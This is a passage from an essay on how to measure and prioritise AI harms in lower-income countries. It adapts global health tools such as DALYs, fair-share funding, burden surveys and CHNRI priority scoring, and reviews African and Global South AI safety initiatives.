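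Damage to elections and public debate has no obvious victim to examine. Allmendinger and colleagues report that changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The drop threatened the sites' income and may have left voters less well informed, but nobody could say how many years of healthy life Turkey lost as a result. Weak journalism might eventually lead to worse hospitals, but any estimate of that effect would be mostly guesswork.

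One solution is to ask people how they compare different losses. Health researchers used a similar method to set disability weights. Joshua Salomon and colleagues surveyed more than 30,000 people, including households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, and asked which of two people with different conditions was healthier. A survey could likewise ask whether it is worse to lose a month's income or to spend a month with a broken arm. This would probably work for money and for time lost to bureaucracy, but it would work less well for elections, since people's answers might depend on whether their own party had won.

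The alternative is to report DALYs, days of income and the number of people denied a right in separate columns. This wouldn't produce one ranking, so governments and funders would still have to decide how much each column matters. But it would avoid the serious distortion of a table with DALYs alone, which would give great weight to medical errors and deadly catastrophes, and almost none to the credit, identity and welfare systems that Orembo considers neglected.

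### Estimating harm where nobody keeps records

Health researchers estimate disease burden even where records are missing. Many countries don't register most deaths, so the Global Burden of Disease study also uses censuses, surveys that ask women about the births and deaths of their children, and verbal autopsies. In a verbal autopsy, an interviewer asks relatives about a dead person's symptoms, and a doctor or computer program decides on the most likely cause of death. For places and years with no data, the study uses statistical models to make predictions from factors such as income and education and from data on similar countries. It publishes an uncertainty range with each estimate.

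These methods can reveal a large hidden burden or create a false one. In India, Neeraj Dhingra and colleagues used verbal autopsies for more than 122,000 deaths to estimate that malaria killed about 205,000 people a year before the age of 70. WHO's estimate at the time was 15,000 at all ages. WHO objected that relatives can't reliably distinguish malaria from other fevers. The dispute shows how much an estimate can depend on the method, but it also made it harder to treat a low number of recorded deaths as evidence that few people had died.

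An equivalent survey for AI would ask about losses, because people often don't know that AI was involved. Interviewers could ask whether anyone in a household had lost a benefit, been refused a loan or lost money through their phone. Investigators would then trace a random sample of those cases to find out what part, if any, software had played. Suppose 2% of households had lost a benefit, and investigators found that software errors caused 15% of these losses. Then 0.3% of households would have lost a benefit because of a software error, or 15,000 in a country with five million households.

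Tracing would be the difficult part, because it requires access to government or company records. Enough legal pressure can make tracing possible, as the court-ordered review in Telangana showed. Surveys would still miss people who never learned what they had lost, such as a trader whom a lender's software never offered a loan. They would also miss rare disasters. A harm that kills one person in 100,000 each year would probably appear only once in a survey of 20,000 households with five members each.

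Statistical models could fill some gaps, but they work best when the same cause has similar effects in different places. Malaria parasites are much the same in Malawi and Mozambique, but welfare software may differ between countries because each government buys or builds its own. A careful study in Telangana would therefore be of little use for estimating errors in Kenya. Estimates for chatbots would transfer better, because millions of people in different countries use the same few AI models. Researchers could measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili and apply the result in both Kenya and Tanzania, adjusting for how many people use it and how easily they can see a nurse.

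Such an estimate would quickly become outdated. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the responses from ChatGPT's default model in conversations about self-harm were bad until July 2025, compared with 8% by the last three months of that year. A survey that began in June and was published the following spring would have described a problem several times as large as the current one. Regular automated tests could keep the failure rates up to date, while slower surveys could measure who was exposed and what happened to them.

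### Eye care, where the burden was already known

Comparing research with need is much easier where health researchers have already measured the need. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026) describes a study that compared research on AI in eye care with each country's prevalence of blindness and number of eye specialists. The team searched four databases for studies published since 2008 and included 6,362 of the 16,886 papers it found.

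| Country | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,824 | 28.7% |
| United States | 1,225 | 19.3% |
| India | 431 | 6.8% |
| South Korea | 261 | 4.1% |
| United Kingdom | 216 | 3.4% |

Research was concentrated in countries with more eye specialists, while many countries where blindness is common produced little. China and India were exceptions, together producing 35% of the papers, almost exactly their share of the world's population. All countries outside the top five combined produced 38%. That group includes rich countries such as Japan and Germany, so the other lower-income countries, with 47% of the world's people, must have produced considerably less than their share.

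This comparison concerns a problem that AI might help to solve, not harm that AI causes. The researchers stress that it doesn't show AI making health more unequal, because the number of papers doesn't measure who can use the technology or whether it prevents blindness. A program developed in Shanghai to detect eye disease might work well in Tanzania, which has 1.3 doctors per 10,000 people compared with about 33 in the United Kingdom. But someone would have to test it on Tanzanian patients, with the cameras and staff that Tanzanian clinics have. The centre wants researchers in lower-income countries to lead more of these tests.

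## Should research funding follow burden at all?

A funder could not decide how to divide a research budget from a table of AI harms alone, even a perfect one. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether medical research money should follow the burden of disease, and most of their objections apply to AI as well. Funding in proportion to burden fails as a formula, mainly because research may be able to do little about the biggest problem. It works better as a check. If a harm's share of research is far smaller than its share of the burden, someone should be able to explain why.

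### What the fair-share principle asks for

In *Global Health and the Scientific Research Agenda*, Flory and Kitcher (2004) compared malaria and tuberculosis's share of health research money with their share of deaths and DALYs. They concluded that both diseases were badly underfunded and proposed the fair-share principle as the standard.

In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) argue that diseases should receive the world's research resources in proportion to the suffering they cause, at least when research has a similar chance of making progress on each. If a respiratory infection causes twice the burden of a type of cancer, and the approaches to both are equally promising, the infection should get about twice the money. By their figures, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis caused 21% of the world's disease burden but received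 0.31% of its health research money, less than a sixtieth of a proportional share.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, defends the principle that research funding should follow burden by imagining a democratic discussion among well-informed people who take one another's needs seriously. He thinks they would choose to fund research this way. In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) argues that Kitcher hasn't justified judging real science by such an imaginary discussion. But the principle doesn't depend on that discussion. If a year of healthy life is worth as much in Chad as in Japan, a sixtyfold difference in research per healthy year lost needs some other justification.

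Flory and Kitcher suggested that rich countries could keep cancer research funding at about its current level and increase the total budget until funding for neglected diseases caught up. AI funders could likewise add money for present harms without cancelling work on catastrophes, but somebody would still have to decide where each additional dollar goes.

### Many small harms or a few terrible ones

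Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, tests proportional funding with a simple model. In one case, 75 patients each lose 40 DALYs to a severe disease and 25 patients each lose 20 DALYs to a milder one. A funder has $12 million, and every $1 million spent on a disease saves one DALY for each patient who has it. Dividing the money in proportion to burden gives the severe disease about $10.3 million and saves a total of 814 DALYs. Spending all the money on the severe disease saves more, 900 DALYs, and all the benefit goes to the patients who are worst off.

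If 25 patients have the severe disease and 75 have the milder one, saving the most DALYs conflicts with helping the sickest. Spending everything on the milder disease saves 900 DALYs, spending everything on the severe one saves 300, and proportional funding saves 660. Millum thinks a fair funder should care about both the total benefit and the worst off, so he proposes a severity-weighted version of the principle. If one patient's disease is twice as bad as another's, that patient's claim on research is more than twice as strong, though Millum does not say how much stronger.

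Wang, in *On the unfairness of the “fair-share principle” for health research*, raises the same problem about adding up small harms. Back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If research on both groups of conditions were equally promising, the fair-share principle would give them almost equal funding, although an average case of malaria is far worse than an average case of back pain. Wang considers Millum's version an improvement, but points out that a funder can't apply it without knowing how much extra weight to give severity.

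AI products can easily cause large numbers of small harms because so many people use them. Suppose a video feed gives ten million people a week of slightly worse sleep, with a disability weight of 0.01. The total is about 1,900 DALYs, the same as 38 deaths that each come 50 years early. Most people would probably want more research on a medical chatbot that caused 38 such deaths than on the video feed, and severity weighting supports that preference.

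Giving extra weight to larger individual losses provides no clear answer about human extinction. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and each person would lose 40 years of life, each person's expected loss is 0.004 years, or about a day and a half, every year. That resembles lost sleep, a small loss spread over billions of people. But if extinction happened, everyone would lose decades. The patients in Millum's model already have their diseases, so he doesn't have to choose between weighting the small risk and weighting the terrible outcome. A funder who weights the outcome will give extinction even more priority than a plain count of DALYs would. One who weights each person's risk will favour people in unusual danger, such as a child in a region where malaria is common.

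### Is AI the cause of AI fraud?

Wang's most important objection is that the Global Burden of Disease study assigns each death to a single cause. It does this so that the deaths from all causes add up to the true total. If someone with both HIV and tuberculosis dies, the study counts the death under HIV. A funder who follows these figures will see a reason to study HIV but none to look for better tuberculosis drugs, even though one might have saved the patient.

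The table is also little help in deciding what kind of research to fund. A new drug could reduce deaths from lung cancer, but so could a higher tobacco tax, which would also prevent heart disease. If funding followed burden, road injuries would get 2–3% of the world's health research budget, although lower speed limits and safer roads might prevent more of them than medical research could. Wang worries that a list of diseases makes medical solutions look natural and draws attention away from poverty, working conditions and other social causes, which do the most damage to disadvantaged people.

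The same problem arises with AI-enabled mobile-money fraud. In a hypothetical set of 100 SIM-swap thefts, criminals used an AI-cloned voice to fool the phone company. Perhaps 30 would have failed without the cloned voice, 60 if the company had checked identities properly, and 50 if the mobile-money service had delayed large transfers. These add up to 140 because some of the thefts could have been prevented in more than one way. Many of them could be labelled "weak consumer protection" as accurately as "AI fraud".

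If funding depends on how a harm is labelled, the label affects which research gets done. The obvious project for "AI fraud" is a detector for cloned voices, while for "consumer protection" it is a study of which identity checks work without locking out customers who have no passport. Better checks would also stop thieves who don't use AI, a benefit that a table of AI harms would leave out. AI still matters because a cloned voice can defeat a check that used to work, but the solution doesn't have to involve AI.

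This objection to the fair-share principle supports part of Orembo's complaint about AI safety. Many of her deployment risks are social causes in Wang's sense, such as a welfare system with no route of appeal. If researchers classify harms by technical failure, even a careful count will omit the missing appeal route. Wang reports a similar tilt in British health research, where 17% of funding goes to the biological causes of disease and 1% to psychological, social and economic ones.

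Wang somewhat overstates how narrow the burden estimates are, since the same study also gives figures for risk factors such as tobacco, which a funder could use instead. But risk factors overlap, as the causes of the thefts do, so their shares add up to more than 100% and can't be used directly as shares of a budget.

A budget divided strictly by harm would leave out research that isn't tied to a particular harm. Nearly a quarter of British health research funding goes to work of general relevance, such as databases that many fields use. The closest equivalent in AI safety is research on the internal workings of models, which might help to detect deception in one model and explain a translation error in another.

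### Where another unit of research does the most good

The fair-share principle makes an exception for problems that research can't yet solve, but Wang argues that this exception doesn't account for cost. For example, researchers know how to proceed with some cancer research using radioactive drugs, but the raw materials are extremely expensive. A funder needs to know how much health each additional dollar would buy, which depends on the size of the problem, the chance of progress and the price.

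Suppose two AI problems have burdens of 900 and 100, and a funder can pay for ten units of research. Each unit might be a year's work by a small team. If a problem receives x units, research removes this share of its burden:

share removed = 1 − e^(−kx)

Here e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly research makes progress. Each extra unit removes less than the one before. Let k be 0.02 for the large, hard problem and 0.5 for the small, easy one.

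| Units on the large and small problems | Removed from the large | Removed from the small | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 163.1 | 0 | 163.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 177.4 |
| 9 and 1 (proportional to burden) | 148.3 | 39.3 | 187.6 |
| 7.7 and 2.3 (best) | 127.7 | 69.1 | 196.8 |

The funder can find the best split by comparing how much burden a little more research would remove on each problem. Under the proportional split, the rate is about 15 per unit on the large problem and 30 on the small one, so some research should move to the small problem. As it moves, the rate falls on the small problem and rises slightly on the large one. With 7.7 units on the large problem and 2.3 on the small one, both rates are about 15.4, and no further move can help. In general, the last unit of research should do equal good on every problem.

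Proportional funding achieves 95% of the best possible result in this example. It does much worse if research on the large problem is nearly hopeless. If k for that problem is 0.001 instead of 0.02, the proportional split removes about 47, while the best split gives the small problem eight of the ten units and removes about 100.

Proportional funding isn't necessarily best even when the problems are equally tractable, as Reiss and Kitcher require. If k is 0.1 for both, the funder should spend all ten units on the large problem, which removes 569, compared with 544 for the proportional split. The small problem should get nothing until the large one has had about 22 units. A proportional split would be exactly right if each doubling of research on any problem removed the same share of its burden. Nobody has shown that research on AI harms follows either pattern of returns.

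For AI, the large problem might be loss of human control and the small one medical translation into Tigrinya. A test set of Tigrinya medical sentences would probably produce results within months, so k for that work is fairly easy to guess. The k for research on keeping advanced AI under control could be high or close to zero, and experts also disagree widely about the size of that problem. A funder who doesn't know k can't calculate the best split, but should probably avoid funding only one problem, because the first few units spent on a small, easy problem cost little and do a lot of good.

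### Knowing what to do and doing it

Research can't help much if the world already knows how to prevent a harm but doesn't. This was Stevens's main objection to campaigners against the 10/90 gap, which he called a "red herring". Praziquantel, for example, could treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, for 30 cents per child per year. Vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had existed for at least 50 years, yet only 53% of children in sub-Saharan Africa received them in 2000. Stevens blamed governments for much of this, including those that taxed medicines. In India, these duties and taxes came to 55%.

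Stevens was arguing against a proposal to make drug companies reinvest part of their sales in neglected diseases, and his publisher promoted free markets and took donations from businesses. But other research supports his claim about existing treatments. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* (Lawn, Bahl and colleagues, 2011) cites several analyses which found that existing methods could prevent about two thirds of child deaths.

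His conclusion that innovation wasn't the problem has held up less well. He cited a failed $60 million American malaria vaccine programme from the 1980s as evidence that governments are bad at research. Two malaria vaccines are now widely available, and the US Army's research institute helped develop one of them.

Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007) found in *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact* that 97% of research grants on child mortality were for developing new or better technology. They estimated that such technology could reduce child deaths by 22%, while making full use of existing technology could prevent about three times as many deaths. The grants came from the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, according to *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*.

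The comparison overstates what existing technology can achieve, because no country reaches every child with every treatment. Sridhar and Batniji's *Misfinancing global health* found that in 2005 the World Bank, the US government and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria spent more than 98% of their money on delivering services, so the 97% does not show that donors neglected delivery. Leroy and colleagues found a lack of research on delivery, such as how to get a known treatment to a remote village, and called for more.

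Experts reached a similar conclusion about babies who die from complications during labour, who numbered roughly 814,000 a year at the time. Lawn and colleagues asked 21 specialists to score 61 research questions. Questions about how to deliver care dominated the top third, including whether transport schemes or cash payments would get more women to give birth in a clinic. The exercise aimed to reduce deaths by 2015, which put slower laboratory research at a disadvantage. A 2040 deadline might have produced quite a different ranking.

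Existing technology may also need research before it works somewhere new. Reiss and Kitcher point out that many vaccines and treatments are hard to deliver to places where poor people live, and that researchers could adapt them. Fraud detectors built for card payments would need similar work before they could protect mobile-money users.

A research note from the UK Parliament gives three reasons why disease persists in developing countries: people don't use existing treatments effectively, the available ones are inadequate or don't exist, and nobody understands the disease well enough. AI harms can be sorted in much the same way, though the judgements are rough:

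| AI harm | What is mainly missing | What would probably help most |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control over advanced AI | Knowledge | Research, then rules that make companies use the results |
| Safety filters that do little better than chance in African languages | Tools that work | Research and test data |
| Medical mistranslation into Tigrinya | Tools that work, and interpreters | Research and staff |
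| AI-generated child abuse images | Use of existing methods | Enforcement |
| SIM-swap fraud | Use of existing identity checks | Enforcement |
| Ration cards cancelled by mistake | Appeals and access to records | Staff and courts |
| Trauma among content moderators | Treatment and compensation | Money and labour law |

Research is the main need for only some of these harms, so a lack of papers about cancelled ration cards is not in itself a serious failing. A donor with $100,000 to address the cancellations may well do more good by funding caseworkers than by funding another study.

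But enforcement raises research questions too, as vaccine delivery does. Would a phone call before each cancellation catch most of the mistakes? How many cases must an auditor sample to find out whether the software is at fault? A randomised trial could answer the first question fairly cheaply, as the Jharkhand trial did for the effect of fingerprint checks on families' rations. Economists and public administration researchers do this kind of work, but it would fall outside the Singapore agenda. Child health funding showed a similar preference for technology, which received 97% of grants.

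### Research on diseases that hardly anybody has

Global health funders don't wait for a large burden before they pay for research. In *A Quantitative Approach to Vaccine Funding*, Dib and Trefethen (2025) compared infectious diseases by research dollars per DALY to look for promising grants for what is now Coefficient Giving. They warn that the same exercise in 1980 would have missed HIV/AIDS, because doctors didn't report the first cases until the next year. Twenty-five years later, it killed more people than any other infectious disease.

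WHO therefore keeps a list of priority pathogens that could cause an emergency and that lack vaccines or treatments. One is Nipah, a virus that often kills the people it infects but has caused fewer than 1,000 known cases since its discovery in the late 1990s. In 2018 WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations set up in 2017, pays for vaccines against many of the same threats, and Nipah was one of its first targets.

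Ebola shows why funding research on a disease with a low current burden can be worthwhile. Canadian government scientists and their colleagues reported in 2005 that an experimental vaccine protected monkeys. By then the disease had caused fewer than 2,000 recorded deaths, so a funder who looked only at current burden would have ignored it. The epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. Because the vaccine already existed, researchers could test it in Guinea in 2015, and they found that it worked.

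Millum argues that the burden that matters is the one people will face when the results arrive, because research takes years to improve anyone's health. Dementia caused about 3.5% of the world's deaths in 2016, and WHO projects that it will cause 7.1% in 2060. Dib and Trefethen use forecasts for 2050, but such forecasts are very uncertain. One forecast of malaria's burden in 2040 ranges from about 12 million to 84 million DALYs.

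The delay between research and its use varies more in AI. A team can train a better Hausa filter in months, so next year's burden is a reasonable guide to funding that work. Research on controlling systems much more capable than today's might not matter for several years, and the number of people such systems have harmed so far is almost no guide to its value. Scientists could turn to COVID-19 after it appeared because most people were still alive and able to respond. If the first AI disaster left too few people to respond, funding that follows recorded harm would come too late.

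Nipah and Disease X therefore answer the objection that work on AI catastrophes should get no funding because such catastrophes have had no victims yet. They are weaker evidence for any particular level of funding. Virologists know that Nipah exists, how often it kills and roughly how it spreads, and they can test a vaccine in animals. Even Disease X has precedents, since new viruses have caused pandemics before. Human extinction from AI has no precedent, so researchers have much less evidence to work from.

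Catastrophic risk also appears to take a much larger share of AI safety funding than pandemic preparedness takes of health research. CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion for the five years to 2026, or $0.7 billion a year. Lawn and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health spent more than $1.9 billion a year on biodefence research. Together, these amounts equal about 1% of global spending on health research around 2010. Other organisations also fund such work, but it is clearly a small part of a field that mostly studies diseases people already have. In AI safety, one donor's budget for catastrophic risks makes up more than half of the funding that Manifund lists. That share could still be right if the danger is large enough, but pandemic preparedness isn't a precedent for it.

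Preparing for rare disasters can also leave common ones short of money. Lawn and colleagues contrast the biodefence budget with the roughly $700 million that the same institutes spent on conditions around birth, and with perhaps $20 million a year for research on newborn survival in lower-income countries, where 98% of newborn deaths occur. Someone can value biodefence and still find the last figure hard to defend.

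### Using proportionality as an alarm

Kitcher wrote that applying the principle mechanically "would be foolish". Millum likewise says that the difficulty is telling justified departures from proportionality apart from problematic ones. On this reading, when a harm gets much less research than its share of the burden, a funder should find out why, but the gap may turn out to be justified.

Dib and Trefethen used their figures in this way. Hepatitis B received about $0.90 of research per expected DALY, compared with $21 for malaria and $84 for HIV/AIDS. That gap overstates how neglected it is, because the data left out research aimed mainly at rich countries and the existing vaccines are already very effective. A bigger problem than research funding is that only 17% of newborns in Africa get the dose they need within a day of birth. Group A streptococcus, the bacterium behind rheumatic fever,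 also received very little research money. They found no vaccine for it and no good reason to think one impossible, so they made grants to develop one.

One funder can also appear to neglect a problem that others are covering. Millum notes that cancer caused 19.7% of Britain's disease burden in 2016 but got only 13.2% of the government's disease-specific research money in 2018. Once charities are included, its share rises to about 26%. A breast cancer charity does nothing wrong by ignoring malaria, and Coefficient Giving's policy of rejecting AI safety proposals unrelated to catastrophe may be equally harmless if somebody else pays for work on welfare software and translation. But if every large funder specialises in the same thing, each can claim that the other work is someone else's job, and it still doesn't get done.

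Wang would rather abandon the principle. She fears that it could become a "thought-terminating heuristic", a number so neat that people stop asking questions. Matching shares of a budget to shares of burden is so easy that a committee might skip the arguments about severity, cost and social causes. This is a real danger with officials who want a quick answer, though the vaccine grants show that the same kind of number can prompt an investigation.

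A lack of warnings does not prove that an AI system is safe. If a tenth of AI safety research dealt with African languages, that share might look fair even if every test prompt was translated from English and missed local scams and insults.

An alarm for underfunded problems can work with poorer data than a funding formula can. Burden estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten are too imprecise to set exact shares, but they are good enough to identify a problem that receives a hundredth of the funding its burden would imply.

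Some mismatches between research and burden are visible without an estimate in DALYs. Safety studies of language models deal overwhelmingly with English, which only about one in five people speak. This is probably partly because most speakers of languages such as Hausa and Wolof have little money to spend on AI products, but that doesn't justify neglecting safety research in those languages.

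## How could AI safety priorities be set so that these risks are counted?

A system for flagging neglected harms is useful only if someone collects the data and funders act on it. Global health now collects such data fairly well but has never found a reliable way to make funders act. AI safety could copy global health's best methods cheaply, but most of the institutions that would give lower-income countries a say are still only planned.

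### Tracking the money

Von Philipsborn and colleagues took their spending figures from G-FINDER, an annual survey of what funders spend on developing drugs, vaccines and tests for neglected diseases. The total was about $2.5 billion in 2007, the first year covered, and about $4 billion a year by the early 2020s, though inflation accounts for much of the rise. HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria received nearly 80% of the money at first and still roughly two thirds in the early 2020s.

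Knowing where health research funding went did not give anyone the power to redirect it. *Aid alignment for global health research* (Viergever, 2011) reports that 11 organisations provided 75% of the funding, which should have made coordination easy. The heads of several of them, including the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, met as a group, but the group published almost nothing about its aims. Funders had agreed on ways to monitor projects and share data, but not on which research to prioritise.

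In 2012 a group of experts convened by WHO proposed a binding treaty requiring every country to spend at least 0.01% of its GDP on research that met the health needs of developing countries. Governments did not adopt the treaty and instead agreed to set up an observatory, which collects more data.

A similar tracker for AI safety would be fairly easy to start, because Manifund's bulletin lists only 13 grant-makers. Each would have to label its grants by the harm they address, the country where the work takes place and the languages it covers. Some grants, such as one to test whether chatbots refuse to help fraudsters in Hausa, would fit several labels, so the funders would need a common rule for dividing them among the labels. Unless the AI companies agreed to take part, their own safety research would be the biggest gap.

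### Paying for products that companies won't develop

Health funders also created product development partnerships. These non-profits use public and charitable money, usually with help from companies and universities, to develop products that wouldn't be profitable enough for a company. In the early 2020s they received roughly half a billion dollars a year, a little over a tenth of the funding that G-FINDER tracks.

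Their best-known success is a meningitis A vaccine that costs less than 50 cents a dose, which the non-profit PATH and WHO developed with the Serum Institute of India. Countries across Africa's "meningitis belt" began using it in 2010, and the disease almost disappeared there. Another partnership, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, developed the first all-pill cure for sleeping sickness. This helped patients but did less to reduce the burden of the disease, because screening and older drugs had already cut reported cases to under 1,000 a year.

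An AI partnership could pay for safety filters in languages such as Amharic and Wolof. The small filters that Azime and colleagues trained suggest development costs would be modest. But a filter needs regular updates as slang and scams change, whereas the meningitis vaccine has worked for years without a redesign. Governments and donors also bought the vaccine for mass campaigns. A Wolof filter would help people only if a phone company, a ministry or an AI developer installed it.

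### Scoring research ideas step by step

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) devised a widely used way of choosing between research ideas. It began as part of the Global Forum for Health Research. Lawn and colleagues used the method for their ranking of research on newborn deaths. It works as follows:

1. The organisers define the task, including whose health they want to improve and how soon.
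2. They ask researchers for ideas, then merge duplicates.
3. They choose the criteria. The original five ask whether research could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether anyone could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would help disadvantaged people.
4. Experts judge each idea separately from one another. On each criterion they answer yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and they skip questions they know too little about.
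5. The organisers average the points for each criterion and multiply by 100.
6. They decide how much weight each criterion deserves, sometimes after consulting patients, officials or other people outside research.
7. They combine the scores, rank the ideas and report how far the experts agreed.

If 20 experts consider whether a question is answerable, and 12 say yes, four say no and four are undecided, the idea scores 100 × (12 + 2) ÷ 20 = 70 on that criterion. The final score is a weighted average:

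priority score = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of weights

In *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health*, Song, Jiang and colleagues used the method to rank ways in which AI and data science might improve health. Their 51 experts scored 155 ideas on feasibility, possible effect on disease burden, potential to change the field, ease of implementation and equity. Ideas for dealing with epidemics ranked highest, including AI to predict outbreaks and better tests for infectious diseases.

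Experts from lower-income countries favoured controlling infections and making diagnosis fairer, while those from high-income countries favoured infrastructure and climate-related analysis. A single combined ranking therefore depends partly on how many people from each group take part. Organisers of an AI safety exercise could show this difference by publishing a separate ranking for each group.

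The exercise asked where AI could do good, so its criteria would need to change before anyone used them to study harm from AI. Experts could ask whether a developer, regulator or ministry would use the result, instead of whether a clinic could deliver a treatment. They could also ask whether the work would happen anyway, since another funder might pay for it or the next generation of models might solve the problem. The scorers should include people who see the harms firsthand, such as fraud investigators and welfare caseworkers.

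The invented scores below show how much the weights matter. The last column gives harm reduction three times the weight of each other criterion.

| Research idea | Answerable | Likely to be used | Reduces harm | Helps the worst off | Equal weights | Harm × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical test sentences in Tigrinya | 95 | 70 | 30 | 85 | 70 | 57 |
| Detecting deception in advanced models | 55 | 75 | 90 | 40 | 65 | 73 |
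| Checking a sample of cancelled benefits | 80 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 53 |

The method also limits how much a catastrophe can dominate the ranking. In a DALY calculation, a harm a thousand times as large counts a thousand times as much, but under this method no idea can score more than 100 for reducing harm. People who distrust guesses about extinction may welcome that limit, but those who consider extinction a serious possibility could reasonably object that the method discards the most important fact about it, the size of the harm.

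Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the experts are sure that research on deception would prevent great harm and half are sure that it wouldn't, that research scores 50, the same as if none of them had any idea. Forecasters differ widely on AI catastrophes, so reporting how much the experts agree would matter as much as the ranking.

Researchers have run dozens of CHNRI exercises, but funders don't have to follow the resulting rankings. A ranking would probably have more effect if a funder promised in advance to spend a fixed sum on the top-ranked ideas. One per cent of the giving in Manifund's bulletin would be $18.5 million, enough for 185 projects of $100,000 each.

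### An African agenda and a Global South network

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, proposed five steps:

- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union

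Only 26.8% of the countries assessed had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and none had a dedicated AI safety institute. Some had computer incident response teams, which could at least detect attacks.

The language tests are the most practical part of the plan. At *AfriGuard*'s scale of 1,000 prompts per language and three labels per prompt, 25 languages would require 75,000 labels. At one minute per label, the labeling would take 1,250 hours, or about seven months for one full-time person. Writing good prompts and finding qualified speakers would take longer, but the cost would still be tiny compared with the budgets of the main AI safety funders.

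A shared institute would suit these tests better than checks on welfare software, which differs from one government to the next.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is further along, though it launched only in February 2026, in New Delhi. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, the Global Center on AI Governance, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes five projects planned for the first year: multilingual tests, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and an assessment of AI tools for health workers.

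These projects cover several harms that the Singapore agenda omits or barely mentions. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what ordinary translation tests can miss. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might not recognise that she needs urgent care.

Extending such work to every language would be very hard. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub, a leading group in the field, works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked at the launch how anyone could sustain careful local testing across thousands of languages. Starting with the most widely spoken languages would be sensible, but it would leave out many people who speak only a less common one.

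The network has supporting organisations and a work plan. Digital Watch's summary of the launch mentions pledges of tools, data and infrastructure but gives no budget. An Indian government official also pointed to the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, in which leading companies agreed to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. If the companies publish usage by country and language, they could fill one of the largest gaps in any estimate of burden.

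### A global fund without money

The largest proposal is a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests starting with $1–3 billion, mainly for countries with very little AI expertise or computing power. Governments and philanthropies would contribute voluntarily. A committee of donors, UN agencies, representatives of recipient countries and others would guide the spending, advised by independent technical panels.

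Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund in February 2026, according to UN India. In July he promised to present recommendations soon (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). In late November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as his proposal. He leaves office at the end of December.

The proposal borrows from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays countries as they meet agreed targets and has disbursed more than $65 billion. The Global Fund estimates that it has helped to save 72 million lives since 2002 (*Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services*, 2026). It still has a funding gap of $5.36 billion (Sassmannshausen, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, 2026). A fund for AI will probably find it harder to raise money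 because it has no record.

One idea is for technology companies to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions. The idea is modelled on an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, which pays for new health products. At that pace, about $130 million a year, the AI fund would need almost 23 years to reach $3 billion. Governments could require airlines to collect the ticket charge, but technology companies could refuse to donate.

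More money would not necessarily mean more safety research, because the fund would pay for skills, computing power, data and national AI strategies, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. These could bring large benefits, but they would also expose more people to AI failures. A country could meet every target for computing power and training while its welfare software kept wrongly cancelling ration cards. Reserving 5% of a $3 billion fund would provide $150 million for testing and appeals.

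### What Bridgetown produced

The November 2026 summit in Barbados ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua. Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford to put it into practice.

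A UN envoy told reporters before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation (Global Issues). The United States may resist anything stronger. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). American companies make many of the most advanced models, and the framework would have limited influence over those companies if their government ignored it.

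| Initiative | What exists | What remains a plan |
|---|---|---|
| African agenda | A paper by 25 researchers and practitioners | An institute, tests in 25 languages and a yearly forum |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Founding organisations and a work plan | Stable funding and testing on a large scale |
| Global Fund for AI | A design and a $3 billion target | The fund and its money |
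| Bridgetown summit | A call to action | A risk framework and shared computing power |

Announcements are a poor measure of progress. In early 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, 20 times the UN's target. When the UN reviewed such promises, it found that several had no clearly identified source of funding.

### Would more representation change the priorities?

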